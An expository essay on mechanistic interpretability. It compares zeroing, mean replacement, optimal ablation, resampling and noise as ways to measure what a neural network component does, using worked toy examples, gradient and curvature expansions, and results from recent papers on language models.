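# Measuring what a neural network component does: masking compared with random perturbation

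## Components, interventions and causal effects

A neural network computes with numbers called weights, which it learns in training, so its builders don't know beforehand what each part does. Researchers find out by changing one part, running the network again on the same input and comparing the two outputs. This is the basic method of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. Most of this work uses two kinds of change. Masking, also called ablation or knockout, replaces a part's output with a fixed value, usually zero. Random perturbation alters the part randomly, either by adding noise or by substituting the value the part has on another, randomly chosen input.

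When asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open language model from Meta, answers Austin. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced which of its neurons mattered for fifty such questions and singled out neuron 8079 in layer 23. They multiplied that neuron's output by factors between 0 and 2 and changed nothing else. In most of the fifty examples, some factor in that range changed the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas. For the Dallas question, they also sorted 23 neurons into six groups by apparent role and scaled each group in turn. This changed the top answer for every group except one, which consisted of six neurons whose automatic descriptions all concerned states.

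Neuron 8079 matters for questions about many different states, so it can hardly store the name of any one capital. The six other neurons may contribute something that other parts of the network also supply, so we can't conclude that they do nothing. Most of this subject consists of working out what we can conclude from such results.

### The parts of a transformer

Llama is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of up to tens of thousands of numbers, at each token's position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which comes from a table. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running vector the residual stream and described every layer as reading from it and adding to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026),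 in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer's update as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h is the stream, Attn and MLP are the two blocks that make up a layer, and h′ is the stream after the attention block has added its share. Apply this layer after layer and the final stream equals the embedding plus the sum of everything that any component has added. One last matrix, the unembedding, then turns the final stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, its logit, and from the logits come the probabilities of the next token.

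Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can alter one term and let the rest of the computation run. However, layer normalisation rescales the stream before each block reads it, so removing a large term also changes the scale of the remaining terms.

Attention heads carry information between positions, and each attention block has several working in parallel. A head computes a query from the stream at the current token and a key from the stream at each token it can draw on. The match between the query and each key determines how much the head takes of that token's value, a third projection of the stream. An output matrix then writes the result into the stream at the current token. Information about Dallas can reach the end of the question, where the model produces its answer, only through attention heads.

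MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) work on each position separately. An MLP layer consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. With x for the normalised stream at one position, and bias terms left out, a single neuron computes

n = φ(r·x)

and adds n·w to the stream. The dot product r·x is large when x points the same way as r. The function φ is a simple bend; the classic choice, ReLU, passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The number n is the neuron's activation. The vector r holds its read weights, which determine what patterns in the stream it responds to, and w holds its write weights, which determine what it adds when it responds. For an attention head the query, key and value matrices play the part of r, and the output matrix plays the part of w. Gated neurons, which Llama and many other recent models use, have a second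 read vector g and compute n = Swish(g·x)·(r·x), where Swish is a smoothed ReLU; as Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out, such a neuron can therefore be strongly negative and subtract w.

The equation implies that changing an activation from n to n′ moves the stream by (n′ − n)·w, so an experiment on the activation alone can move the stream only along w, whatever r is. The direct effect on the input to a later neuron with read weights r′ is proportional to r′·w, so it is zero if r′ and w are at right angles.

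### Concepts as directions, and why finding one is not enough

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for concepts spread over many neurons. Barez and colleagues use "concept" to mean a distinct, reusable unit of information, such as "a dog" or "the colour red", that recurs across contexts. A concept is a direction if there is a vector v in the space of activations such that x·v is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent, and moving x along v changes the model's behaviour as the concept's presence would. A neuron reads the concept if r lies partly along v, and writes it if w does.

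Some concepts may take a form other than a direction. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define features as directions, while Barez and colleagues allow curved surfaces too. They also warn that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal.

Many claims about concepts rest only on evidence that a network's activations contain the relevant information. This evidence usually comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), early work largely assumed that it did. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes models trained on synthetic tasks that encoded properties irrelevant to the task. Smaller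 models encoded less of this irrelevant information and did the task just as well.

A striking attention pattern is also an unreliable sign that a head is important. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews studies in which researchers could remove some of the most prominent heads with negligible loss, while some inconspicuous heads proved critical.

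A layer's activations can correlate with a behaviour without causing it. Suppose a probe predicts refusal very well from a layer's activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, note that earlier layers might encode some other concept that drives both those activations and the refusal. The probe result would look the same in that case, so it shows only that refusal can be decoded from the layer. Testing whether the layer causes refusal requires changing the layer.

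### Interventions and their effects

An intervention gives a component a value it would not have taken by itself. Write Y for some number computed from the model's output, x now for the whole input, and do(n = n′) for the act of setting a component to n′. The effect is then

effect = Y(x) − Y(x, do(n = n′))

which is the measure that Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, use, in slightly different symbols. The effect belongs to one input; studies usually average it over many. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, separate hard interventions, which fix a component at a constant, from soft ones, which replace the rule that computes it. Setting neuron 8079 to zero is hard. Doubling it is soft, since the result still depends on the input.

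The measured effect depends on the choice of Y. The most common choice is the logit margin, the score of the correct answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one. It is sensitive because it changes long before the answer does, but it combines two changes into one number. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave small language models two-step questions, including one about *The Lion King* with Simba as the intermediate step and Scar as the answer. Replacing the activations of twelve neurons with their activations on the first-step question raised the logit of the intermediate name by a median of 4.1 and lowered that of the correct answer by 3.7. The margin between them fell by about eight, as it would have if only one of the logits had changed by that amount.

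An alternative for measuring general damage is loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token, averaged over ordinary text. Loss doesn't require choosing a wrong answer for comparison, but changing a component that serves one rare fact will barely affect it. A third option is to compare the whole distribution over next tokens before and after the change, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over tokens of p·log(p/q), where p is the old probability and q the new. This detects any shift in the distribution, including shifts between two equally good wordings.

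Effects also differ in the route they take. A neuron's output n·w goes straight down the stream to the unembedding, and every later layer reads it on the way. The total effect of changing the neuron includes everything those later layers then do differently. The direct effect leaves that out: the experimenter holds later components at their original outputs, so that only the straight path remains. For the logit margin it comes to roughly (n − n′)(w·u), where u is the unembedding vector of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, up to the scale set by layer normalisation. Total and direct effects can have opposite signs. (Mediation analysis uses the words differently: there the total effect is that of changing the input, and the part that passes through a component is its indirect effect.)

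Masking is the older idea, and it comes from medicine. In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca connected a patient's loss of speech with damage to the left frontal lobe, and neurologists have reasoned from lesions to functions ever since. Animal researchers can now be more selective, silencing only the neurons that were active while a mouse learned something. Masking applies the same reasoning to a network component by setting its output either to zero (zeroing) or to its average over a reference set of inputs (mean replacement). Unlike a brain lesion, masking is reversible, so an experimenter can run the same network on the same input with and without the component.

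Random perturbation leaves the component active but makes its signal wrong. The experimenter may add noise (random numbers) to activations, weights or input embeddings, or may resample, which means replacing the component's output with its output on another input, the donor. The closest method in brain research is electrical stimulation, which developed alongside lesion studies and imposes activity where a lesion removes it. Its effects are known to depend heavily on circumstances. Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, report that stimulating the circuits around the hippocampus, a region central to memory, can improve or impair recall, depending on the location, timing, frequency and task.

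### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when the component's normal contribution is removed. It is sufficient if, with the rest of the network still in place, supplying that contribution restores the behaviour in a run that otherwise lacks it.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses a toy circuit to distinguish necessary components from sufficient ones. The circuit responds to the phrase "Nobel Peace". A head carries "Nobel" forward to the next position, and a neuron in the following layer fires when both words are present there. The circuit is run once on the phrase and once on a corrupted input. Copying corrupted values into the first run breaks the behaviour at the word embeddings, the head's output or the neuron's output, so all of them are necessary. Copying values from the first run into the corrupted run restores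 the behaviour only at the neuron. Restoring the head's output alone does not work because the neuron still lacks "Peace".

A component can also be sufficient without being necessary. If several components each carry a strong enough signal to determine the answer, this redundancy means that supplying any one of them produces the answer, even though removing any one leaves it unchanged. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that the effect of copying in a donor's value is generally unrelated to the effect of removal. The first depends on the difference between the donor's and receiver's activations and the second only on the receiver's activation, so neither limits the other without further assumptions. Yavuz found such redundancy in real models. In 17 of the 28 cases where altering all twelve neurons flipped the answer,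 two subsets with no neurons in common each met the criterion for a flip by itself.

Researchers can test a single neuron for both necessity and sufficiency. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) located a neuron in layer 2 of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, that responds to Barack Obama's name under various spellings. Multiplying the neuron's activation by −3 cut the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123 and left its score for Donald Trump at 0.996. To test sufficiency, they took questions about well-known people, places and other subjects, replaced the name with the letter X, gave that position an average activation pattern and then switched on the neuron for the missing name. One of the model's five most likely tokens was the start of a correct answer in 63.3% of 109 questions, compared with 1.8% when they switched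 on a neuron for a different name.

Both results are striking, but I would trust their selectivity more than their labels. At −3, the neuron writes the reverse of its usual vector at three times the strength, which could destroy recall that would have survived simply removing the neuron. The sufficiency test used the best of nine injected signal strengths for each name, ranging up to 200 times the normal departure from the average, and the model already answered the 109 questions correctly with the name in place. The same procedure had weaker and less consistent effects in other model families.

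### Three things called memory

Researchers often use such experiments to find where a model "remembers" something, a word that covers at least three cases. A fact held in the weights, such as that Austin is the capital of Texas, can be retrieved with many wordings and in any conversation. Text memorised word for word, such as a software licence or a famous speech, is also held in the weights, but the model produces it as a particular sequence and may fail to continue it if the preceding words change. Information held only for the current context, such as a name the user mentioned two paragraphs ago, is not stored in the weights. It exists in the prompt and the activations computed from it, and is lost when they are discarded. Salehjahromi and colleagues therefore distinguish parametric knowledge, which training has left in the weights, from context-window information.

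A model can draw on more than one source of information to answer a prompt. If a user writes that Texas has moved its capital to Houston and then asks for the capital, the model has Austin in its weights and Houston in its context. If masking a head switches the reply from Houston to Austin, the head may have been copying from the prompt, in which case the switch doesn't show where the model stores the fact about Austin.

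Even for a plain fact, an effect on recall does not show where the fact is stored. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), an early search for factual knowledge in single neurons, reports that suppressing or amplifying certain neurons changes how strongly a model expresses a fact. Salehjahromi and colleagues observe that a strong causal effect may reveal an important step in a distributed process rather than the place of storage. The Obama neuron, for example, may only recognise the name, in which case silencing it would cut off facts that remain intact in later layers.

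## What zeroing and random perturbation each measure

Zeroing, resampling and noise can each rank a different component first, even in a network simple enough to work out by hand. Take an output that adds up three components,

Y = 3a₁ + 2a₂ + 5a₃

and a set of test inputs on which a₁ is always 2, a₂ is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and a₃ is always 0.

Zeroing a₁ lowers Y by 3 × 2 = 6 on every input. Zeroing a₂ lowers Y by 2 when a₂ is +1 and raises it by 2 when a₂ is −1, so the effect always has size 2 but averages to zero. Zeroing a₃ has no effect because a₃ is already 0.

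Resampling a₁ or a₃ changes nothing, because a₁ is 2 and a₃ is 0 on every input. For a₂, the donor has the same value half the time. Otherwise a₂ changes sign and Y changes by 4. The mean squared effect is therefore 16/2 = 8, and the root-mean-square effect is √8 ≈ 2.83.

Random perturbation adds noise with mean 0 and variance 1 to one component at a time. Y changes by 3, 2 or 5 times the noise, so the root-mean-square effects are 3, 2 and 5. The table also includes mean replacement, which leaves a₁ at 2 and a₃ at 0 but sets a₂ to 0.

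| Component | Zeroing | Mean replacement | Resampling | Unit noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ (always 2) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| a₂ (+1 or −1) | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 2 |
| a₃ (always 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

All twelve numbers are correct. Component a₁ adds a large constant to Y, which only zeroing removes. Component a₂ is the only reason Y differs between inputs. Component a₃ is inactive on these inputs, but changing it by one unit would change Y more than changing any other component by one unit. For example, a₃ might respond only to French, while the test set is all English.

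### From slopes to effects

Real networks bend and rescale what their components write, so Y is not a weighted sum. For a small enough change, though, it behaves almost like one. Let a be a component's output, now a vector, and let g be the gradient of Y with respect to a: the list of slopes that give the change in Y per unit change in each coordinate. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives, or curvature, which describes how those slopes themselves change as a moves. Changing a to a + δ then changes Y by

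g·δ + ½δᵀHδ + remainder

Zeroing is the case δ = −a, so it changes Y by about −g·a + ½aᵀHa. The effect defined earlier, original output minus altered output, has the opposite sign. The leading term, −g·a, multiplies the component's current output by Y's sensitivity to that output. It is zero if the component outputs zero or if nothing downstream uses its output.

A large activation can therefore have a small zeroing effect. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) zeroed directions found by a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. In an example they chose after the main analysis, Google's Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language spoken in Turkey. Zeroing one direction raised this to 0.403, while zeroing another changed the activations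 four times as much but barely changed the probability. The slopes predicted both results closely. Across four model-autoencoder pairs, slope-based predictions had the right sign in 91–97% of the single-direction zeroings that had any effect.

For noise, δ is a random vector ε whose coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance σ². The slope term g·ε is as often positive as negative and averages to zero. The curvature term leaves an average change of

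½σ²tr(H)

where the trace, tr(H), is the sum of the diagonal of H. *Invariant backpropagation* (2015) gives this formula for noise on a network's input, and *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) arrives at the same diagonal as the leading term for noise on activations.

The average hides most of what noise does. In the three-component example H is zero, so noise has no average effect on Y at all. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024), which concerns noise added to weights during training, likewise notes that the slope term can have large effects even though it averages to zero. Squaring each change before averaging keeps it:

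mean squared effect of noise ≈ σ²‖g‖²

where ‖g‖² is the sum of the squared slopes. The component's own value appears nowhere in this formula. It matters only indirectly, because the slopes may differ at different values of a. A silent component with steep slopes will therefore show a large effect, as a₃ does.

The noise ranking also depends on the scale of each activation. If we replace a₃ with b = 10a₃ and its coefficient with 0.5, the network computes the same function. Zeroing and resampling also give the same results, but unit noise on b has an effect of 0.5 instead of 5, so a₁ now ranks first. Trained networks can be rescaled in the same way. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's read weights and bias by ten and dividing its write weights by ten leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but noise of a given size on its activation then has a tenth of the effect.

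Multiplicative noise behaves more like zeroing. If a random factor 1 + ε scales a component's output, Y changes by about ε(g·a), the first-order effect of zeroing times a random number, so a silent component shows no effect. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) uses multiplicative noise on weights, so noise on a neuron's write weights changes nothing on inputs where the neuron is silent, however strong the noise is. One reason the paper gives for choosing noise is that noise degrades a model gradually, whereas zeroing tends to make it fail catastrophically. That is a good reason not to jump straight to zero, but it doesn't by itself favour randomness, because multiplying an output by 0.9, then 0.8 and so on, as in the experiment on neuron 8079, is also gradual.

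### The average contribution and the variation around it

Zeroing differs from resampling mainly in how it treats the part of a component's output that is the same on every input. The output is a = μ + d, where μ is its average over the test inputs and d is its deviation from that average on the current input. If the slopes g are the same on all inputs and the curvature is negligible, the mean squared effects are as follows, where V is the variance of g·a, the component's contribution to Y.

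| Intervention | Change in a | Mean squared effect on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | −μ − d | (g·μ)² + V |
| Mean replacement | −d | V |
| Resampling | d′ − d | 2V |
| Noise | ε | σ²‖g‖² |

Here d′ is the donor's deviation. Zeroing removes both the average and the deviation. Mean replacement and resampling leave the average contribution in place, since μ cancels from the change. Resampling has twice the squared effect of mean replacement because it replaces one deviation with an unrelated one, and their variances add. The entries for a₂, 2 and 2.83, therefore differ by a factor of √2.

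Setting the component to some other constant c would give (g·(μ − c))² + V. No constant does less damage than the mean, and zeroing does more damage the further g·μ is from zero. Li and Janson note in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that this advantage depends on the downstream computation being linear and the error being squared. In a strongly nonlinear network, the mean can be an arbitrarily poor replacement.

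In practice the slope varies between inputs, which affects averages of unsquared effects. Guo, Li and Chen write the average first-order effect of an intervention as the average change in a times the average slope, plus the covariance between the change and the slope. For mean replacement and for resampling from random donors, the average change is zero, so the signed average depends only on how the slope covaries with the activation. A component with a constant slope, such as a₂, therefore gets a signed average of exactly zero, even though it determines every difference in Y.

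### Resampling as a share of variance

Statisticians have long used resampling to find out which inputs to a model, such as a flood simulation, account for the spread of its results. Their measure is the total Sobol index, which *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) defines as the share of the output's variance that one input explains, alone or together with others. With Y′ for the output after redrawing that input, the index is

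S = E[(Y − Y′)²] / 2Var(Y)

where E stands for the average. The 2 in the denominator offsets the doubling that comes from using two draws, so an input that determines the output alone has an index of 1. In the example Var(Y) is 4, all of it due to a₂, whose index is 8/(2 × 4) = 1. Both other components have an index of 0.

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, apply this formula to the attention and MLP blocks of language models, with the logit margin as Y. They compute it once for swapping in a donor's value and once for zeroing, then subtract. Under a model much like the split above, with C for the squared effect of the varying part and N for that of the constant part, they prove that, up to error terms,

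S(swap) = C/Var(Y) and S(zero) = (C + N)/2Var(Y)

so the difference is (C − N)/2Var(Y). They interpret a positive difference as a sign that the component carries content specific to the input, and a negative one as a sign that the computation needs the component to be there, whatever it carries.

The difference between the two indices separates a₂ from a₁. Guo, Du and Chen describe a positive difference as meaning that wrong content is more disruptive than no content, but this is true of any component with an average of zero, even in a purely linear network, because a swap involves two deviations and zeroing only one. This alone can raise the ratio of the two indices to as much as 2. They measured a ratio of 2.31 for the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small on factual recall, which, sampling error aside, requires curvature or slopes that vary with the input.

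An ideal Sobol index can't exceed 1, so Guo, Du and Chen treat any higher value, whether from swapping or zeroing, as a warning that the intervention may have pushed the network off-distribution, into a state that ordinary inputs never produce. This rule seems too strict for zeroing. N has no upper limit in their own formula, and zeroing a₁ gives 36/8 = 4.5 in a network where every step of the arithmetic is exact. Although a₁ is never 0 on the test inputs, that doesn't make the measured effect of 6 any less accurate.

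For swapping, a value above 1 is more informative. The ideal index assumes that a network's components vary independently, but they don't, because they all depend on the same input. Suppose Y = a₁ − 0.9a₂ and a₁ always equals a₂. The two terms nearly cancel, so Y hardly varies. Resampling a₁ alone breaks the cancellation and gives an index of 100. In a small synthetic network that Guo, Du and Chen built to have this kind of dependence, the index rose from about 0.01 with closely matched donors to more than 1 with random ones.

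### How sensitivity limits variation

Noise measures the squared slope and resampling measures variance, and an inequality connects them. For an input a that is independent of the others,

S ≤ C_P · E[(∂Y/∂a)²] / Var(Y)

where the constant C_P depends only on how the values of a are distributed. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* recommends the right-hand side as a cheap first screen, and *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) extends it to averages that give some values of a more weight than others. For a Gaussian input, C_P is the input's variance. The bound is then roughly the mean squared effect of noise as large as the input's own natural variation, divided by Var(Y). If Y is linear in a, the two sides of the inequality are equal.

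The inequality works in only one direction. If Y is insensitive to a component across the whole range of values it takes, resampling can't have much effect. But high sensitivity, as with a₃, doesn't show how much variation the component carries. Even the first implication fails for a component that jumps between two separate values. If a is always +1 or −1 and Y switches abruptly when a crosses 0, then Y is flat at both values, so small noise has no effect even though swapping +1 and −1 changes Y completely.

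### Which question calls for which method

Zeroing a component directly tests how much the current output depends on what the component is contributing, including the part that is constant across inputs. A researcher needs mean replacement or resampling to measure how much of the difference between one input and another passes through the component. Adding noise measures how far the output would move if the component's value were slightly different, whether or not the component is active on the inputs being tested.

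These questions correspond to different everyday claims. "The model needs this layer to work" is a claim about the effect of zeroing the layer. "This layer carries the name of the country" is a claim about how the layer's output varies with the country. Zeroing alone can't support that claim, because the layer might contribute the same large vector whatever the country. The claim that a rarely active component could change the output if something switched it on is about sensitivity.

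Li and Janson call an intervention a total ablation if the replacement value is independent of the input, as it is in zeroing, mean replacement and resampling from random donors. Adding noise is only a partial ablation, because a + ε still depends on a. If Y barely changes under weak noise, the network may still use the component heavily but not be sensitive to small errors in it.

Li and Janson also distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It deletes information about the input, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. In their example, a classifier has two possible inputs and relies on a single component to tell them apart. If that information is deleted, a sensible output would be 50% for each label, which gives a loss of log 2, about 0.69. If the component's value is instead swapped for its value on the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the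 wrong label and the loss is infinite. Both interventions remove the same information, so the whole difference is due to spoofing. The difference would be less extreme under the Sobol-style index, which uses the squared change in logits, because logits stay finite.

### Where the expansions fail

The formulas with g and H assume a small change, but zeroing removes the component's whole output. The formulas' error is well documented because researchers often use the slope term g·δ instead of running the intervention. This shortcut, called attribution patching, needs only one backward pass in total (the calculation that training uses to obtain slopes) to estimate the separate effect of changing each component.

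In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared such estimates with real interventions in models of up to 9 billion parameters. In most of these interventions, they replaced activations with those from the same input with one word or name changed. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects, depending on the model and task. For one attention head in GPT-2 small, the estimated effect was too low by a factor of 4.4, and the head ranked 27th by estimated effect but 7th by true effect.

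Adding the curvature term ½δᵀHδ often reduces the error substantially. In Gemma-2-2B, on a task of completing a date with a later year, it cut the error from 7.4% to 0.6%. In three of the models tested, the correction also worked well for zeroing. But in Pythia-410M, on sentences where the model must work out who received an object, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the changes were so large that the omitted higher-order terms outweighed the terms kept. Splitting each change into five steps and recomputing the slope and curvature at every step reduced the error to 18%.

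For factual recall, the corrections reduced the error only slightly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the error was 53% with slopes alone, 51% with curvature and 49% with five steps. For facts, then, the expansions help explain what an intervention measures but predict its result poorly.

Most of the curvature of Y with respect to a neuron arises in later layers, so it can't be inferred from the neuron alone. Zhang and Wang found that it was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. Changing two components at once by δ₁ and δ₂ also adds a cross term δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂, where H₁₂ contains the mixed second derivatives of Y with respect to the two components, so the effects of masking each one separately may not add up to the effect of masking both.

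The expansion can also fail because of thresholds. Zhang and Wang's error bound requires the curvature to change smoothly between a and a + δ. The smoothed activation functions in most current models meet this condition, but ReLU doesn't because it has a sharp corner. Even a smooth function can be almost flat over a long stretch. If a component's output keeps a later neuron far below its threshold, the slope and curvature are both close to zero. The expansion then predicts that zeroing the component will have almost no effect, and weak noise appears to confirm this, but zeroing it may switch the later neuron on.

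Normalisation layers can hide the effect of removing a component because they divide the stream by a measure of its size. If a component writes in the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it shrinks the stream, the division undoes the shrinkage, and the output stays the same. A common estimate of direct effects treats the divisor as a constant, so it assigns such a component an effect it doesn't have. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this estimate on GPT-2 small by comparing it with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted each attention head's output from the final stream. The estimate was off by an average of 49% of the typical true effect.

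They then replaced the divisors with constants, one normalisation layer at a time, training the model further after each replacement so that it could recover. In the resulting model the error was necessarily zero, because only a linear step separates the final stream from the logits. Attribution patching, which has to account for all the later layers, did not become significantly more accurate. Evidently, the nonlinearity of the attention and MLP layers is enough on its own to make attribution patching inaccurate.

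A researcher can check for these failures without computing any derivatives. Multiplying a component's output by 1 − t changes Y by about −t(g·a) + ½t²aᵀHa. If the slope term dominates, halving the output has about half the effect of zeroing it. If not, the changes at t = ½ and t = 1 determine both terms, and the researcher can check the formula with a third run at t = ¼. These runs test only the straight line from a to zero, but noise or a donor's value can cross a threshold in another direction.

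## Choosing the value that replaces a masked component

Later layers take the residual stream as input whether or not a component has added to it, so masking a component always means replacing its output with some value. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that a transformer has no null value for a component's output. Researchers who want a constant replacement have mostly chosen one of four: zero, the component's mean output, its most common output, or the constant that harms the model's performance least.

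Suppose a component outputs 1 on 60% of the test inputs, 4 on 30% and 10 on the other 10%, and Y equals that output.

| Replacement | Value | Mean squared change in Y | Mean absolute change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 15.4 | 2.8 |
| Most common output | 1 | 10.8 | 1.8 |
| Mean | 2.8 | 7.56 | 2.16 |

The mean, which here is a value the component never takes, does the least damage if we square the changes. If we don't square them, the most common output does the least damage. The least harmful constant therefore depends on how the experimenter scores the damage and, in a real network, on what later layers do with the output.

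### Computing each value

Zeroing requires no data or extra computation, but it relies on zero acting as the absence of a signal in later layers. This is reasonable for a ReLU neuron that is silent on most inputs, since its output is usually zero. It is also reasonable for a network trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, so later layers are trained on zeroed inputs. Li and Janson accept zeroing as an accurate measure of lost information in such networks, but they expect dropout to make components redundant, which makes behaviour harder to localise. For most attention heads in language models, there is no comparable reason to regard zero as neutral.

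Mean replacement requires one pass over a reference set to record the component's outputs, which are then averaged. The main difficulty is choosing the set. A standard test, indirect object identification, uses sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and Mary gives something to someone; the model should answer John. For this task, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) averages over 128 sentences with three different names, separately for each sentence template and token position. The average keeps the component's response to the sentence's structure but not its response to a repeated name. An average over the original sentences would keep both, because they all repeat a name. Free text has no templates to align, so an average over it mixes positions that have little in common.

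In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama proposed replacing a neuron's activation with its most common value, a method they called peak ablation. They divide the neuron's range into narrow bins, find the bin that contains the most activations and use its midpoint. This takes little more computation than finding the mean, but it requires choosing a bin width. Peak ablation relies on the assumption that a neuron stays at a resting value unless the input contains something relevant to it. Some neurons have two peaks. For example, component a₂ from the earlier example is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Replacing it with either peak has a mean squared effect of 8, compared with 4 for replacing it with its mean of zero.

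The fourth constant is Li and Janson's optimal ablation. They choose

a\* = arg min over c of E[L(Y(x, do(a = c)), Y(x))]

where Y is now the whole output distribution, L measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the intact model's, and E is the average over the test inputs. No formula gives a\*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They also prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average. Resampling from random donors, for instance, amounts to drawing a constant at random for each input, so its expected damage is an average of the damage done by different constants. An average can't be lower than its smallest member.

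Finding the best constant requires training. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate components, allows up to 1,000 training steps per component, stopping early if the constant no longer improves. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, so finding the best constant for each could take 156,000 steps. These constants change when several components are masked together, and retraining them for every combination a search might try is impractical.

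Li and Janson acknowledge two further weaknesses of optimal ablation. A component that always sends a strong, exact signal may have no neutral value. Training can also find constants that activate a mechanism the model didn't previously use for the task. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many such mechanisms idle would waste the network's capacity.

### Lost information and disruption

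The usual objection to zeroing is that zero is arbitrary. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zeroing in its main experiments, acknowledges that this choice is arbitrary, and repeats the experiments with mean replacement. Later layers learn to process only the kinds of states that occur during training. If zeroing a head produces a state unlike those, the model may do badly because it lacks the head's information or because later layers process the unfamiliar state badly. We can't tell from the drop in accuracy how much each cause contributed.

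Masking much of a network at once can disrupt it severely. Researchers do this to test a circuit, a small set of components and connections thought to be sufficient for a behaviour, by replacing everything outside it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) masked 71–95% of the connections in a family of language models. With zeroing, models of 410 million parameters or more answered fewer than 0.4% of questions correctly. With means taken at each token position, accuracy ranged from 14% to 68% across the models. Neither replacement carries information about the individual input, so the loss of that information can't explain the collapse under zeroing. The collapse could still be partly a real loss, because zeroing also removes whatever the masked connections carry on every input, while the means preserve it.

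Zeroing can also overstate how well a circuit works on its own. *Through the Looking Glass* kept only the components it had found necessary for a prediction and replaced the rest. The prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeroing and 3% with resampling. Many of the replaced components had been lowering the predicted token's logit, so zeroing them could raise that logit above its value in the intact model.

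Strictly requiring activations to stay on-distribution would rule out almost every experiment. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so changing one neuron alone nearly always creates a combination that never occurs naturally. They focus instead on whether the new value gives later layers false information. A value taken from another input can be very misleading in this sense, even though it is ordinary. An unfamiliar value does no such harm if it has the same effect on later layers as the original.

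### The argument against constants

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues argue in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that replacing a module's output with zero or its mean tests the wrong claim. Researchers who say that a module doesn't matter for a task usually mean that its output carries no information relevant to the task, even if the model relies on the output having its normal range and spread. They rarely mean that the model doesn't use the output at all, since replacing it with enormous numbers would wreck the model. Chan and colleagues therefore use resampling, which preserves the range and spread but breaks the connection with the current input.

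A constant can be a poor replacement for a module's output. If the outputs lie along a curve, their mean can fall off the curve and be as unnatural as zero. Training never constrained how the network responds to such a point, so the constant can have an arbitrary effect on the score. For example, a model that predicts a number might answer higher when an irrelevant module's output is set to its mean. Mean replacement would then worsen predictions that were already too high and improve those that were too low. Comparing the masked model's predictions with the intact model's, rather than with the correct answers, would avoid these opposite results, but the irrelevant module would still appear to have an effect.

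Their last reason is that a constant removes variation the model may depend on. In their example, a model trained with dropout normally uses modules M1 and M2, but switches to M3 when M2 is zero. Zeroing M2 therefore does almost no harm, whereas resampling it does a lot. Both results are correct, because the model uses M2 but can manage without it.

Resampling is the natural test of a claim that a component's information is irrelevant, since replacing irrelevant information should not harm the network's performance. Li and Janson's proof favors the best constant for measuring how important a relevant component is, because it shows that any extra damage from a random donor comes from spoofing, the insertion of false information.

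### Zeroing as complete removal

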